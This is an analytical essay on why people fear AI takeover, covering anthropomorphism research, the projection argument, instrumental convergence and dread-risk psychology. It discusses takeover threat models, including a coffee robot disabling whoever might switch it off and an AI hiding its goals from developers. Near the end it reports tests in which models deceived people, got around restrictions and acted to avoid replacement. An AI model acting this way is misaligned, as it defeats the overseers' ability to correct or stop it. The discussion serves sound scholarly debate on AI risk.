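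Attributing a mind to an AI system can also go along with trusting it. Freire and colleagues describe a preregistered study by Clara Colombatto, Jonathan Birch and Stephen Fleming in which participants who credited ChatGPT with more knowledge, memory and reasoning were more likely to take its advice. Those who credited it with more emotion were slightly less likely to. This fits the survey reasonably well, since in both cases people seem warier of a machine that feels than of one that thinks. However, the study was correlational, so participants may have judged ChatGPT intelligent because they already trusted it.

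An older experiment did manipulate human-likeness. According to Chicago Booth, Adam Waytz, Joy Heafner and Epley put participants in a driving simulator. Some drove themselves, some rode in a silent self-driving car, and some rode in a self-driving car named Iris, which explained what it was doing in a soothing female voice. Iris's passengers found the car more intelligent and trustworthy than the other participants did, and had lower heart rates and startle responses. When the simulator staged an accident, they blamed the car, its engineer and its manufacturer less than the people who had driven themselves did.

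A soothing voice may therefore make people less alarmed about a system without making it any safer. If the same holds for more powerful AI, human-likeness could lead people to underestimate the risk of takeover, whereas critics of AI fear usually assume it leads people to overestimate that risk. Human-likeness could also hide structural harm. Iris's passengers were more lenient toward the people who had built the car, and Freire and colleagues worry that phrases like "the AI decided" conceal the role of the managers who bought a system and the engineers who configured it. They also cite Gabriela Scorici and colleagues' term *humanwashing*, which means giving AI products human-like personas that mislead people about what the products can do and what harm they may cause.

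In their review, Freire and colleagues think that describing AI systems as autonomous minds can support both inflated hopes and catastrophic fears, perhaps in part by making speculative agents vivid. But they say that the causal role of anthropomorphic framing still needs investigation. Their review is selective rather than systematic, so they may have missed a relevant experiment. The closest one they cite is by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, who found that stories about existential risk raised people's concern about catastrophe without lowering their concern about present harms. That experiment measured the effect of the stories, but did not isolate the effect of how human the AI in them seemed.

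An experiment on anthropomorphism and fear of AI would need to test different human-like cues separately. Going by the results so far, a friendly voice calms people, while the thought that a machine has feelings makes many of them uneasy. A study that combined the two might find no change in fear, even if each had a strong effect, because the effects could cancel out.

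## The argument that fear of AI takeover is a projection of human nature

Someone can be right that an AI system pursues goals and still be wrong about what it is after. Several prominent scientists think that people who fear an AI takeover make this mistake by crediting a powerful machine with the ambitions of a power-hungry human. Their reasoning, put together from several essays, goes like this:

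1. People expect intelligent strangers to want dominance.
2. This expectation evolved for dealing with other humans.
3. AI systems did not evolve as humans did, so they have no inherited drive to dominate.
4. The expectation is therefore no evidence about what AI systems will do.
5. Fear of an AI takeover is therefore unsupported.

The argument's conclusion does not follow from its factual claims, some of which are plausible, because the case for expecting a takeover need not assume that AI systems would wish to dominate. The argument is appealing because it offers both an explanation of the fear and a reason to dismiss it.

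### Alpha males, ghosts and golems

The psychologist Steven Pinker (2015), in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, argues that stories of AI catastrophe "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". He defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, whatever that goal is. In his view, despots and serial killers are products of natural selection in one primate species, so a machine could be brilliant without wanting to rule anybody. He finds it telling that many people who predict catastrophe never imagine AI developing "along female lines", able to solve problems but with no desire to dominate.

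In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun suggest that we mistakenly link intelligence with ambition because of how our ancestors evolved. Intelligence helped our primate ancestors gain social rank, and rank helped them reproduce. But intelligence does not itself create a drive to dominate, just as horns can help an animal win fights without making it want to dominate. Zador and LeCun speculate that if we had evolved from orangutans, which live largely alone, or from elephants, whose females live in close cooperative groups, we might associate intelligence with cooperation instead.

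Quillette's *Irrational AI-nxiety*, a 2017 essay by a psychologist, traces the fear to an evolved wariness of strangers. Before courts and police, unfamiliar humans were always a potential threat, and selection would have favoured people who grew wary at the smallest sign of them. This wariness should also have increased with the strangers' apparent strength. Twenty sets of tracks are scarier than one, and an abandoned weapon is scarier than a fishing pole, which may be why people worry most about the most capable AI. The essay uses aliens and ghosts as test cases, because people give both the motives of human enemies although neither is a living human. People imagine that aliens would cross the galaxy to plunder us, and that an ordinary person who dies could return as a psychopath with memory and language intact.

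In the Los Angeles Times article *The real reason we're afraid of robots* (2020), the psychologist Iris Berent instead argues that the fear comes from our intuition that mind and matter are separate things. We are astonished when a ball starts rolling by itself, but not when a person gets up from the couch. In her view, a thinking machine frightens us because it mixes the two categories, and we then mistake our fear for a sign that the machine is hostile. Berent thinks this is why, centuries before computers, Jewish legend told of the golem, a clay figure that comes to life and rebels against its makers.

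Some critics attribute the fear to the psychology of particular people. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of arguments about AI risk, includes one speaker's argument that talk of extinction comes from men's anxiety about losing status to smarter machines.

### Do people expect strangers to want power?

None of these essays describes an experiment showing that people expect intelligent strangers to want dominance. Berent cites extensive testing in many societies, but it concerns the intuition that mind and matter are separate, and Berent only infers that this intuition leads to fear.

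Aliens and ghosts are weak test cases for the projection argument, because storytellers need conflict and give almost any character a reason to attack. Many popular stories also feature friendly aliens. *Irrational AI-nxiety* contrasts the fear of aliens with people's kinder fantasies about psychics and faith healers, and attributes the difference to healers belonging to our own group. Group membership does not explain why people imagine guardian angels as kind, since angels are powerful, intelligent and not human.

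The explanations also lead to different predictions. If Berent is right, any object that mixes mind and matter should be unsettling, but many people live happily with Berent's own examples, the voice assistant Siri and the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner. In the driving simulator described in the previous section, a human voice made passengers calmer. The essay on strangers does better, since it predicts that people will fear strong machines more than weak ones. But sensible people would do the same, because a powerful system with unknown goals can do more harm than a weak one. Fear that rises with capability is therefore not a sign of distortion.

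Humans plausibly evolved to be wary of outsiders in general. The more specific claim that we evolved to expect intelligent outsiders to want to rule us would need the kinds of evidence that psychologists have for the quick detection of snakes. Old stories do not provide this evidence, because storytellers may have borrowed the theme of the rebellious creation from one another. Berent notes, for example, that the golem resembles Adam.

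A shared instinct also cannot explain why people disagree. Pinker and LeCun presumably inherited the same wariness as the researchers who expect a catastrophe, so something else must account for the difference, perhaps temperament, reading habits or the arguments each side has considered.

### Has AI escaped natural selection?

Zador and LeCun say that AI has no survival instinct because it never had to evolve. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that AI is evolving now. Natural selection needs only three conditions: individuals vary, some variants leave more copies than others, and copies resemble their originals. Hendrycks thinks that AI systems in a competitive market meet all three, and that selection will make them selfish, as it usually does in nature.

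In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accept the three conditions but reject the prediction that AI systems will become selfish. Dog breeding also meets the conditions, yet it has produced many meek and obedient animals, because people kill dogs that attack them or keep those dogs from breeding. They argue that the outcome depends on who controls reproduction. At present developers decide which AI systems get successors, so they can select against selfishness in the same way.

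Boudry and Friederich give the most careful defence of the claim that AI lacks our drives, and they acknowledge its limits. Breeders can select for dangerous traits, as an army might select for lethality, so a "domesticated" AI system need not be safe. If AI systems began copying themselves without supervision, they would "go feral", like escaped farm animals, and selection could favour selfishness after all. Boudry and Friederich agree that this could be gravely dangerous.

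A clever system might also work out what its breeders want and hide the traits they would reject. Boudry and Friederich answer that only an already selfish system would hide selfish aims, so deception cannot explain where the selfishness came from. This is a good answer to Hendrycks, but a system could hide its aims for reasons other than selfishness. A system that cared only about planting trees might hide that goal if it expected its developers to remove it, since without the goal it would plant fewer trees.

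The dispute has continued in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, where the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels warned about AI systems that can evolve. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) explains that they distinguish between humans controlling reproduction and selection arising by itself in an open environment. They also point out that developers will have to judge complex systems by their outward behaviour. Boudry replies in *What Does AI Want?* that dog breeders managed for millennia without knowing any genetics. The analogy is limited, however, because dogs could not work out what breeders were looking for, whereas an AI system might.

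AI can also acquire human traits without natural selection. Developers train language models on human writing, which is full of people who lie, bargain and cling to power. Boudry accepts that models can mimic deceptive humans, but says they only appear to deceive because they have no survival of their own at stake. Such a model could still cheat someone out of her savings. So even if no AI system evolved a drive to dominate, some of what we know about people may still apply to systems that learned to imitate them.

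### Hanson on "othering" and Carlsmith's reply

The economist Robin Hanson also thinks that prejudice inflates the fear of AI. In Quillette's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), he accuses people of "othering" AI, or treating it as a dangerous outsider and closing ranks against it. Pinker thinks people are afraid because they wrongly imagine that AI will have human ambitions. Hanson, by contrast, expects AI to think and act roughly as humans do, because firms will design it to fill human roles. He blames the fear on prejudice and ignorance of what future AI will be like. A critic cannot easily use both accounts, because AI that is much like us may pick up our ambitions, and Hanson loses one reason for trusting AI if it turns out very different.

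Hanson's other reason is that good behaviour depends less on kindness than on incentives. Working adults could band together, kill all the retirees and take their property. Hanson thinks they refrain mainly because they fear punishment, disapproval and becoming the victims of the next such revolution. Laws and competition could restrain AI systems in the same way. Hanson also suggests that fear of conflict with AI could cause one, if people kept capable AI systems enslaved and the systems revolted.

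The philosopher Joe Carlsmith grants Hanson that people have a long history of mistaking harmless strangers for killers, and that efforts to keep AI under control do involve fear of an uncontrolled other. But he argues that some differences justify fear. If Bob likes to murder people and is gaining power, his neighbours are not bigots for locking their doors. Carlsmith adds that the people most worried about AI are worried about what it would do. They generally do not mind that its mind would run on silicon, and would care about its welfare if it could be happy or suffer.

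Carlsmith also thinks Hanson moves too quickly from training AI for human jobs to giving it human values. An employee can do a job well for years without sharing the employer's values. Laws protect people only while somebody can enforce them, so Hanson's point about retirees depends on workers fearing enforcement. If AI systems come to hold most of the hard power, nobody may be able to enforce laws against them.

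Hanson also argues that future humans, like AIs, will probably develop values that would horrify us, so AI deserves no special alarm. Carlsmith replies that, if so, we have reason to worry about future humans too. He is uneasy about what this might justify, since few people want to dictate their descendants' values, but that unease doesn't make a bad future any better.

Hanson's charge is stronger against the assumption that AI systems would all take the same side. People often see outsiders as more alike than they are. Clever humans have never united against everyone else, and AI systems with different goals might have just as little reason to unite against humans. Anyone who predicts a takeover by many systems needs to explain why those systems would cooperate.

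### A takeover without a will to power

*Instrumental convergence* is the thesis that agents with very different goals have reason to seek the same means, such as resources and continued operation. *Fetch The Coffee!*, a response to an online debate that included LeCun, quotes an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. In it, a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. Someone might switch the robot off on the way, but it can press a button to disable that person first.

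Suppose the robot has a two per cent chance of being switched off and nothing else can go wrong. It delivers the coffee 98 times in 100 if it ignores the button, and every time if it presses it. Since the robot's only goal is to deliver the coffee, pressing the button is better, and would still be better if the chance were one in a million. This is true even though the robot has no hatred, no survival instinct and no interest in ruling anyone.

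Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, sets out the general reasoning. An agent chooses whatever it expects to best serve its final goal, which it pursues for its own sake. For almost any goal, it will do better if it keeps running, nobody changes the goal, and it has more resources and information. It therefore has a reason to seek all of these, even if its goal is harmless. When people control the off switch and the resources, it also has a reason to weaken their control.

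Getting from there to catastrophe requires several more assumptions. The system must be capable enough to succeed, and its developers must have failed to remove the tendency before releasing it. The argument also relies on the *orthogonality thesis*, roughly the claim that high intelligence does not guarantee any particular final goal. Pinker accepts much the same idea when he says that being smart is different from wanting something. He uses it to argue that a brilliant machine need not want to rule us, but it equally implies that such a machine need not care about us.

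Pinker thinks engineers will build safeguards against single-minded machines, as they do for table saws and food processors, and will have plenty of time to correct mistakes because progress is slow. This is a reasonable kind of answer, although AI has advanced much faster since 2015 than he expected. But it is a claim about engineering, so if it is wrong, the robot will press the button whether or not people have projected alpha-male psychology onto it.

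Tarsney also used mathematics to examine how much of the thesis holds. He imagines an agent whose goals are unknown, so that it is as likely to value one outcome as any other. Roughly, an option gives the agent more power if it lets the agent bring about a wider range of outcomes or of probabilities over outcomes. On some precise versions of this definition, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the option with more power.

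But many options cannot be ranked by power without knowing what the agent wants. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes, and an agent must choose between a veto and a boost. The veto rules out one outcome of its choice and makes the other nine equally likely. The boost gives one outcome of its choice a probability of 3/12 and each of the others 1/12. An agent that hates one outcome and is happy with the rest should take the veto, which guarantees it a good result, whereas the boost leaves a one in twelve chance of a bad one. An agent that likes only one outcome should take the boost, which gives it a one in four chance of success instead of one in nine.

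Tarsney concludes that the thesis contains some truth but may predict little in a world with many agents, where none can hope for total control and grabbing power is risky. It predicts more if an AI system has a good chance of near-absolute power, because the ability to bring about almost anything helps with almost any goal. Even then, one agent's power need not come at the expense of another's. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, each willing to accept any topping the others suggest, so that each has absolute power over the pizza. Conflict arises when agents want different things and none will give way.

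### What the critics of instrumental convergence say

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accuses defenders of the instrumental convergence thesis of conflating three claims: that power would help with many goals, that many agents will pursue it, and that many agents will pursue it so far that, if they succeed, humanity permanently loses control. A prediction of takeover needs the third claim, which is much stronger than the other two. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare.

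The example shows that an agent won't necessarily pursue something just because it would be useful. It is less informative about whether AI systems will have comparable scruples, and Thorstad accepts that their goals sometimes go wrong. In one case, an agent whose reward depended on seeing fewer dry tomato plants put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. In another, an agent that had learned to open chests with keys began collecting keys and ignoring the chests. Thorstad replies that these were simple systems and that nothing so far comes close to the degree of error a takeover would require. He also put a scenario of Russell's to the language model GPT-4o, asking whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up a cure for cancer. It refused for sensible moral reasons, but a model's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what it would do during a long task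 with real obstacles.

Thorstad's objections to the mathematics are stronger. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that, in a certain kind of model, an agent does best by keeping its options open under most ways of assigning rewards. In a small world with one "off" state and several rooms, for example, an agent whose largest reward lies in the off state will shut itself down. But if the rewards are shuffled at random, the largest will usually land in one of the rooms, because there are more of them, and the agent has to stay on to reach it.

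Thorstad points out that an agent acts only on the rewards it has, not on shuffled versions of them. Turner's theorem is therefore informative about real systems only if training gives them goals roughly as a shuffle would. Thorstad also imagines Dreamland, a place an agent can enter but never leave, with a vast number of harmless states such as counting sheep. By Turner's method of counting, most shuffles would favour Dreamland over the ordinary rooms. If this were a sound prediction, engineers could make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland. Anyone who finds that absurd has to accept that counting states is a poor guide to whether an agent will resist shutdown.

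Dreamland is a serious problem for arguments that treat goals as random, but it does not apply to the coffee robot, because we know that robot's goal. Tarsney also does not claim that the goals of real AI systems will be anything like random.

Other critics doubt that AI systems have the kind of goals that would lead to a takeover. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell observes that a person who goes to get a cup of coffee does not start hoarding the world's resources. That is true of people, who get tired, have other things to do and mostly care about their neighbours, but using it to predict AI is itself a kind of projection. Boudry avoids this problem. He thinks present systems have only narrow, temporary targets and would sit idle for ever if nobody gave them a task. Researchers at the AI Futures Project,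 which publishes scenarios of AI development, respond that people in the leading laboratories describe AI in terms of motives because doing so helps them predict it. Dennett calls this the intentional stance. Boudry's objection becomes weaker as people give AI systems broader and longer-lasting tasks.

### When a debunking argument works

The last two lines of the projection argument amount to a *debunking argument*, an argument that a belief is unsupported because its cause would have produced it whether or not it was true. In *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking*, Vavova summarises the evolutionary versions as "you just believe what you do because you evolved to". Philosophers have mostly used them against beliefs about morality and religion.

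An evolved origin does not by itself discredit a belief. Lions are dangerous, and our fear of them may well have evolved for that reason. *Evolutionary debunking arguments, commonsense and scepticism* discusses the philosophers Griffiths and Wilkins' view that accuracy and fitness can go together, because a belief may help an animal survive by being true. To debunk a fear, a critic has to show that the process behind it is unreliable for the matter in question. The projection argument therefore relies heavily on the fact that AI did not evolve as we did.

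Even a successful debunking removes only the support that the intuition gave. Bayes' rule makes this clear:

odds of danger after the fear = odds before × P(fear | danger) / P(fear | no danger).

If people would feel the same fear whether or not AI was dangerous, the fraction equals one and the fear should not change their estimate of the risk. Suppose a woman's other evidence supports a five per cent chance of takeover, but a feeling of menace has pushed her estimate up to 20 per cent. If she learns that she would have had the feeling anyway, she should go back to five per cent, but she has no reason to go to zero. If the feeling were instead 1.2 times as likely when AI is dangerous as when it is not, her estimate should be just under six per cent.

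So the conclusion that fear of takeover is unsupported applies only to people who have no other reason for it. Berent recognises this and says that the psychology does not prove a robot rebellion impossible. Boudry and Friederich explicitly leave instrumental convergence outside the scope of their paper. Anyone who wants to dismiss the fear altogether has to find a fault in the instrumental convergence argument, as Thorstad tries to do, because its soundness does not depend on who finds it frightening.

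Frightened people probably accept weak arguments for what they already fear, so a critic could object that the reasons are not independent of the fear. But comfortable people may also accept weak arguments for staying that way, and the remedy in both cases is to examine the argument.

### Anthropomorphism in 81 papers

The projection argument would apply much more widely if scholars' own arguments depended on assumptions that AI is human-like. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed academic papers on existential risk from AI to look for such assumptions. Their database searches in September 2024 returned 233 results. After they removed duplicates and papers that did not fit their criteria, 81 papers remained, and at least two of the three reviewers read each one.

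They conclude that anthropomorphic and speculative ideas of AI dominate this literature. Many papers define AI by comparing it with humans, often as a rival that must beat us at games or tests. Many also link loss of control to consciousness, sentience or similar inner states. One predicts that AI will develop motivations once it becomes aware of its own mortality, which is a clear case of the projection Pinker describes. Almost none discuss the chips, money, companies and politics that any future AI would depend on.

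The review is good evidence that much of this writing is careless about what AI is, but weaker evidence that the fear of takeover rests on projection. This is partly because the reviewers use "anthropomorphic" broadly. A paper can compare the planning abilities of AI and humans without assuming that AI wants what humans want. The review is also qualitative and does not test whether each paper's conclusion would hold without the human-like language. It excludes books and blogs, although Bareis and colleagues cite an earlier finding that these dominate the debate. This leaves out some of the best-known statements of instrumental convergence.

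### Pets and tools are projections too

Assuming that AI is human-like can also make it seem safer than it is. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Anthropomorphic Optimism*, describes anthropomorphism as using one's own brain to predict something that works too differently for the prediction to be reliable. His main example is biologists who, before 1966, believed that predators would limit their breeding to avoid exhausting their prey, as a sensible human tribe might agree to do. When the biologist Michael Wade later created the extreme laboratory conditions under which selection could act on whole groups, the animals kept their numbers down by eating eggs and larvae, especially female ones.

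The biologists' mistake was hard to see because they never said that evolution thinks like a person. They unconsciously picked a solution they liked and then found evolutionary reasons for it. Yudkowsky, who is best known for warning about AI, says people do the same when they discuss AI. When he tells them that an AI will not necessarily work as they do, they come up with a new reason why it must.

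Several critics of takeover fear rely on comforting comparisons. *Irrational AI-nxiety* warns against treating AI like a hostile tribe, but then predicts that AI will resemble dogs because we will make it to serve us, and says a powerful AI could have the temperament of a panda. Pinker compares AI with food processors, and Zador and LeCun compare it with cooperative elephants. These comparisons do show that intelligence can exist without aggression. But an AI system is neither a panda nor a warlord, and unlike a food processor, it might look for ways around its safety controls.

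Domestication is a better argument than the dog comparison alone because it gives a cause. Developers choose which systems to keep, and their choices shape what the systems do. Like instrumental convergence, the argument should be judged by whether its proposed cause will operate as described, regardless of how reassuring dogs are.

The behaviour of actual AI systems can help to test both arguments. In recent tests and incidents at AI laboratories, models pursuing tasks people gave them have sometimes deceived people, got around restrictions or acted to avoid replacement, even against instructions. *Quanta Magazine* objects that in one famous test, researchers had told the chatbot to achieve its goal at all costs and had given it the information it needed to copy itself. That is a good reason to doubt that the chatbot wanted to live, but a weaker objection to instrumental convergence, which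 predicts that a goal supplied by someone else is enough to produce such behaviour. The evidence does not show how people's fears evolved or that any model wants dominance. It does show that a system can work against human control without having inherited a drive to do so, a possibility the projection argument does not account for.

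## Dread: why some risks frighten more than their death tolls

People can fear a danger that has no motives. Americans in one survey rated nuclear power as riskier than motor vehicles, which kill far more people every year. Since the 1970s, psychologists have explained such gaps between perceived risk and death tolls by the qualities of a danger, such as whether it can kill many people at once and whether people choose to face it. An AI takeover would have several of the most frightening qualities, so people might dread it even if they never imagined a hostile machine. It is less clear whether that dread would distort their judgment.

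### Thirty hazards and nine questions

The engineer Chauncey Starr had proposed using economic data to work out which risks a society accepts in return for which benefits. In *How safe is safe enough?*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) asked people instead. Seventy-six people from the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, rated 30 activities and technologies, from swimming and food colouring to handguns and nuclear power, on the same set of qualities. Researchers call this method the *psychometric paradigm*.

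Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the study with 75 Americans whom they recruited online in 2013. One group ranked the hazards by the risk of dying from them. They gave the safest hazard a score of 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so a hazard that seemed twice as risky got 20. Another group scored the benefits to society in the same way. Everyone then rated each hazard from 1 to 7 on nine qualities:

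- whether people take the risk voluntarily
- whether death comes at once or later
- how well the people exposed know the risk
- how well science knows it
- whether personal skill or care can prevent harm
- whether the risk is new or old
- whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers
- whether people can think about it calmly or dread it at gut level
- how likely an accident or illness is to be fatal

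The average answers for three of the hazards show how far these qualities can differ from one another.

| | Nuclear power | Smoking | Motor vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk (lowest possible score = 10) | 64 | 56 | 50 |
| Involuntary | 5.1 | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| Controllable | 2.2 | 5.0 | 4.4 |
| Kills many at once | 6.0 | 2.4 | 4.1 |
| Dreaded | 5.3 | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| Fatal | 5.7 | 5.1 | 4.7 |

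Participants thought smoking was nearly as likely to be fatal as a nuclear accident, but they saw it as a risk that smokers choose and that kills people one by one. They dreaded it about as little as they dreaded driving.

The nine qualities overlap. Hazards that people dread, for instance, also tend to be ones they consider fatal; the correlation was 0.75, where 1 would be a perfect match. Factor analysis looks for a few combined scores, or factors, that capture most of the differences between hazards. Each quality has a *loading* on each factor, which is its correlation with that combined score. The share of all the variation in the ratings that a factor captures is the average of its squared loadings:

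share = (*l*₁² + *l*₂² + … + *l*₉²) / 9.

In the 2013 data, the first factor accounts for 47 per cent of the variation in the nine ratings (its squared loadings add up to 4.23, and 4.23 / 9 = 0.47). The second factor accounts for another 37 per cent, so two factor scores for each hazard preserve 84 per cent of the variation.

Researchers name each factor after the qualities that load heavily on it. In the 2013 data, one factor, *dread risk*, combined gut-level dread, lack of control and deaths in large numbers, and to a lesser extent how fatal and involuntary a risk is. The other, *unknown risk*, combined how new, delayed and poorly understood a risk is. *Perception of risk* (Slovic, 1987) made these names standard, but the factors were less distinct in the original 1978 data, where the rating for gut-level dread loaded almost equally on both, at 0.67 and 0.60.

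### Does the unknown frighten people?

Fox-Glassman and Weber's results suggest that a new and mysterious technology won't necessarily seem riskier for that reason. Each extra point on the dread factor went with about 4.4 more points of perceived risk, but each extra point on the unknown factor as a whole went with about 4.5 fewer. Handguns, which are familiar and well understood, had the highest perceived risk of all.

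The results were harder to interpret when Fox-Glassman and Weber used all nine individual qualities together to predict perceived risk. Newer hazards seemed riskier, but so did hazards that were well understood by the people exposed to them. These estimates are unstable because there were only 30 hazards and the qualities overlapped so much. Still, they are a reason not to assume that AI frightens people because nobody understands it.

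The term "perceived risk" can also mislead. *Question Order Effects in Multidimensional Risk Perception Measurement* (Meier and Song, 2025) describes earlier studies in which people rated how risky something was overall, as well as its likelihood, its severity and their feelings about it. Severity and feelings predicted the overall rating more strongly and more consistently than likelihood did. A person who calls AI takeover "very risky" may therefore mean mainly that it would be terrible.

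Meier and Song then varied the order of the questions in an experiment with 1,352 people. Those who had already rated likelihood gave ratings of severity and feeling that were closer to their likelihood ratings. But people who rated severity and feeling first gave much the same likelihood ratings as everybody else. This is some evidence against the idea that dwelling on how dreadful a hazard is makes it seem more probable, though real dread might have more effect than answering a question about fear.

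### Judging by liking

The *affect heuristic* is the habit of judging a thing's risks and benefits by how one feels about it. Someone who likes AI will tend to see large benefits and small risks, and someone who dislikes it will tend to see the reverse. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe et al., 2024) reviews earlier research and describes this inverse relationship as a common finding across technologies. The pattern is odd because actual risks and benefits need not be opposed. Surgery, for example, is dangerous, and people accept the danger because surgery is very useful.

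An inverse relationship between perceived risks and benefits does not by itself show that feelings are responsible, since some technologies really are safe and useful. Melissa Finucane and colleagues therefore gave people information about only a technology's risks or only its benefits. People who learned that a technology had large benefits tended to rate its risks lower, even though the information did not mention risks.

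Yet neither the 1978 study nor its replication found a significant relationship between perceived risk and perceived benefit across the 30 hazards, probably because one group rated the risks and another rated the benefits. If the link comes from each person's own likes and dislikes, averaging over different people can hide it. The affect heuristic may therefore explain why some people fear AI more than others do better than it explains why people in general fear some AI harms more than others.

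### A thousand risks

Thirty hazards are a small sample of the things people worry about. *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception* (Hussain, Mata and Wulff, 2024) reports ratings of 1,004 risk sources, called the Basel Risk Norms. One group of 1,506 people rated how risky or safe the sources were, and another group of 2,360 rated them on the nine qualities.

The nine ratings explained 81.8 per cent of the variance in perceived risk, even for items that Hussain and colleagues had held back when fitting the model. Different people rated the qualities and the risks, so the result cannot be due to individuals trying to give consistent answers. The qualities predict which hazards people find risky on average, but the figure doesn't show how well they predict any one person's fears.

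The evidence for the usual two factors, dread and unknown risk, was weaker. Two components captured almost 80 per cent of the variation in the nine ratings, but the first, which resembled dread, accounted for nearly all of this. The second captured only slightly more than the third, fourth or fifth. It also did not match unknown risk, because the first component was related at least as strongly to ratings of how new and how unknown a hazard was. When Hussain and colleagues supplemented the nine ratings with a model of the words people associate with each hazard, the variance explained rose to 91 per cent. The improvement came partly from emotional associations and partly from how common or familiar the words were.

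Artificial intelligence is one of the 1,004 items, but the article does not report its individual scores. They would be of limited use here anyway, because Hussain and colleagues finished collecting the data in October 2022, just before the public release of ChatGPT, and "artificial intelligence" could have meant anything from a chess program to an autonomous weapon.

The clusters can also change from one hazard to the next. *Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026) examines American perceptions of COVID-19, mpox and the vaccines against each. Ratings of catastrophe, dread and fatality clustered together every time, as did ratings of how little the public and scientists knew. However, lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a third cluster for half of the hazards. Dread risk is therefore a reasonable name for a recurring pattern, but treating it as a single mental mechanism,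 let alone an inherited one, would be a mistake. Lack of control and involuntary exposure are also the qualities most closely related to consent, so their separation from dread matters for the dispute over whether dread is an error.

### Where AI falls on the scales

The most direct use of the method for AI is an Italian study, *Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence* (Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues, 2025). In April 2025, 300 workers, about half of them in information technology, rated seven digital hazards on a scale from 1 to 7. Generative AI scored 4.5 for unknown risk, while none of the other six hazards scored above 3.6. Its dread score of 4.4 was close to those for phishing and password theft, but its overall riskiness score was only 3.9, compared with more than 6 for each of those crimes.

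Workers saw AI as the most unknown of the hazards and one of the least risky, as one might expect if unfamiliarity adds little to perceived risk. Those who dreaded AI more considered it riskier, with a correlation of 0.47, whereas those who found it more unknown did not. But the survey defined AI as tools that generate text, images and video, such as ChatGPT, and listed it among everyday office hazards, so the ratings don't show how workers judge the risk of an AI takeover.

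Other studies mixed the two kinds of harm. Castelo and Ward (2021), in *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence*, told 400 people that AI might put many humans out of work and that it might develop its own goals and hurt humans. The participants then rated the risk of relying on AI for medical tasks, for driving and in general. Because they had heard both warnings, it is impossible to tell which affected them more.

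Brauner and colleagues came closest to separating takeover from diffuse structural harm. They asked 1,100 Germans about 71 possible developments in the next decade, including various social effects and AI perceiving humans as a threat. Perceived risks and benefits together explained 96 per cent of the differences in how positively people valued the developments, and expected likelihood had no significant relation to value. But the participants did not rate the developments for dread, control or consent. None of these studies had people rate takeover and diffuse structural harm separately on the qualities that make up dread risk, so any claim that takeover scores higher is an inference from what the scenarios are like.

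### The roads after September 11

The best-known evidence that dread changes people's behaviour, as well as their ratings of risk, comes from the United States after the terrorist attacks of September 11, 2001. Gigerenzer (2006), in *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire*, uses the term "dread risk" more narrowly than Slovic, for an improbable event that kills many people at once. Gigerenzer predicted that after such an event people would avoid flying, some would drive instead, and more would die on the roads as a result.

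Air travel did fall, and traffic on interstate highways rose for a year. According to Science News' *9/11's Fatal Road Toll*, Gigerenzer first estimated that 353 more people died in car crashes in the last three months of 2001 than the average for the same months of the previous five years. That exceeds the 266 people who died aboard the four hijacked planes. He later estimated about 1,500 extra deaths for the full year. *Perception of Risk and Terrorism-Related Behavior Change* cites other researchers' figure of 2,170.

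The estimates vary so much partly because nobody can observe how many people would have died on the roads without the attacks. An average of earlier years is a crude substitute, since the economy, the weather and ordinary trends in driving also affect road deaths. Some people may also have driven to avoid new airport delays rather than out of fear.

Fear also had different results in different places. Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer (2012) compared American regions and found that driving increased most where there were plenty of highways and cars. Closeness to New York, where the attacks had caused the most stress, mattered less. According to the Max Planck Society's *More traffic deaths in wake of 9/11* (2012), Spanish driving habits did not change in the same way after the Madrid train bombings of 2004. After the London bombings of July 2005, people used the Underground less and cycled more.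 Over the next six months there were 214 more cyclist casualties, a rise of about 15 per cent, but no detectable increase in car accidents.

We can't tell from the travel data whether Americans overestimated the danger of flying, because, as with the antelope earlier, behaviour does not reveal belief. In late September 2001 it was also reasonable to think another hijacking more likely than before. But many travellers do seem to have neglected the danger of driving instead. Something similar could happen with AI. A government that feared an AI takeover might put all advanced AI under one agency or one trusted company, and so make it easier for a few people to hold unchecked power. Whether that would be a bad trade-off depends on both risks, and someone who considers only the dreaded one will overlook the trade-off.

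### Why many deaths at once might be worse

Several researchers think natural selection made people especially sensitive to disasters that strike many at once. *Scales of risk and adaptive ‘dread’* presents dread as an adaptive overestimate of risk, useful in the same way as a smoke detector's false alarms.

*When Dread Risks Are More Dreadful than Continuous Risks* offers a different defence, which doesn't require any exaggeration. A group loses more when 100 people die at once than when ten die each year for ten years, even though the death tolls are equal. If the yearly deaths come at the start of each year, and we ignore births and other deaths, the sudden event removes 100 × 10 = 1,000 years of life over the decade, while the gradual one removes 10 × (10 + 9 + … + 1) = 550. People who die later in the gradual case can work, defend the group and have children in the meantime. Simulations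 of growing populations also show that sudden deaths do more harm, especially when the victims are young. A stronger reaction to sudden mass death could therefore be sensible for a small group.

This argument shows that the reaction might have been useful, but not that it evolved for that reason. It also supports giving sudden death only limited extra weight. The difference in the example is less than twofold, and it matters less when the comparison covers centuries.

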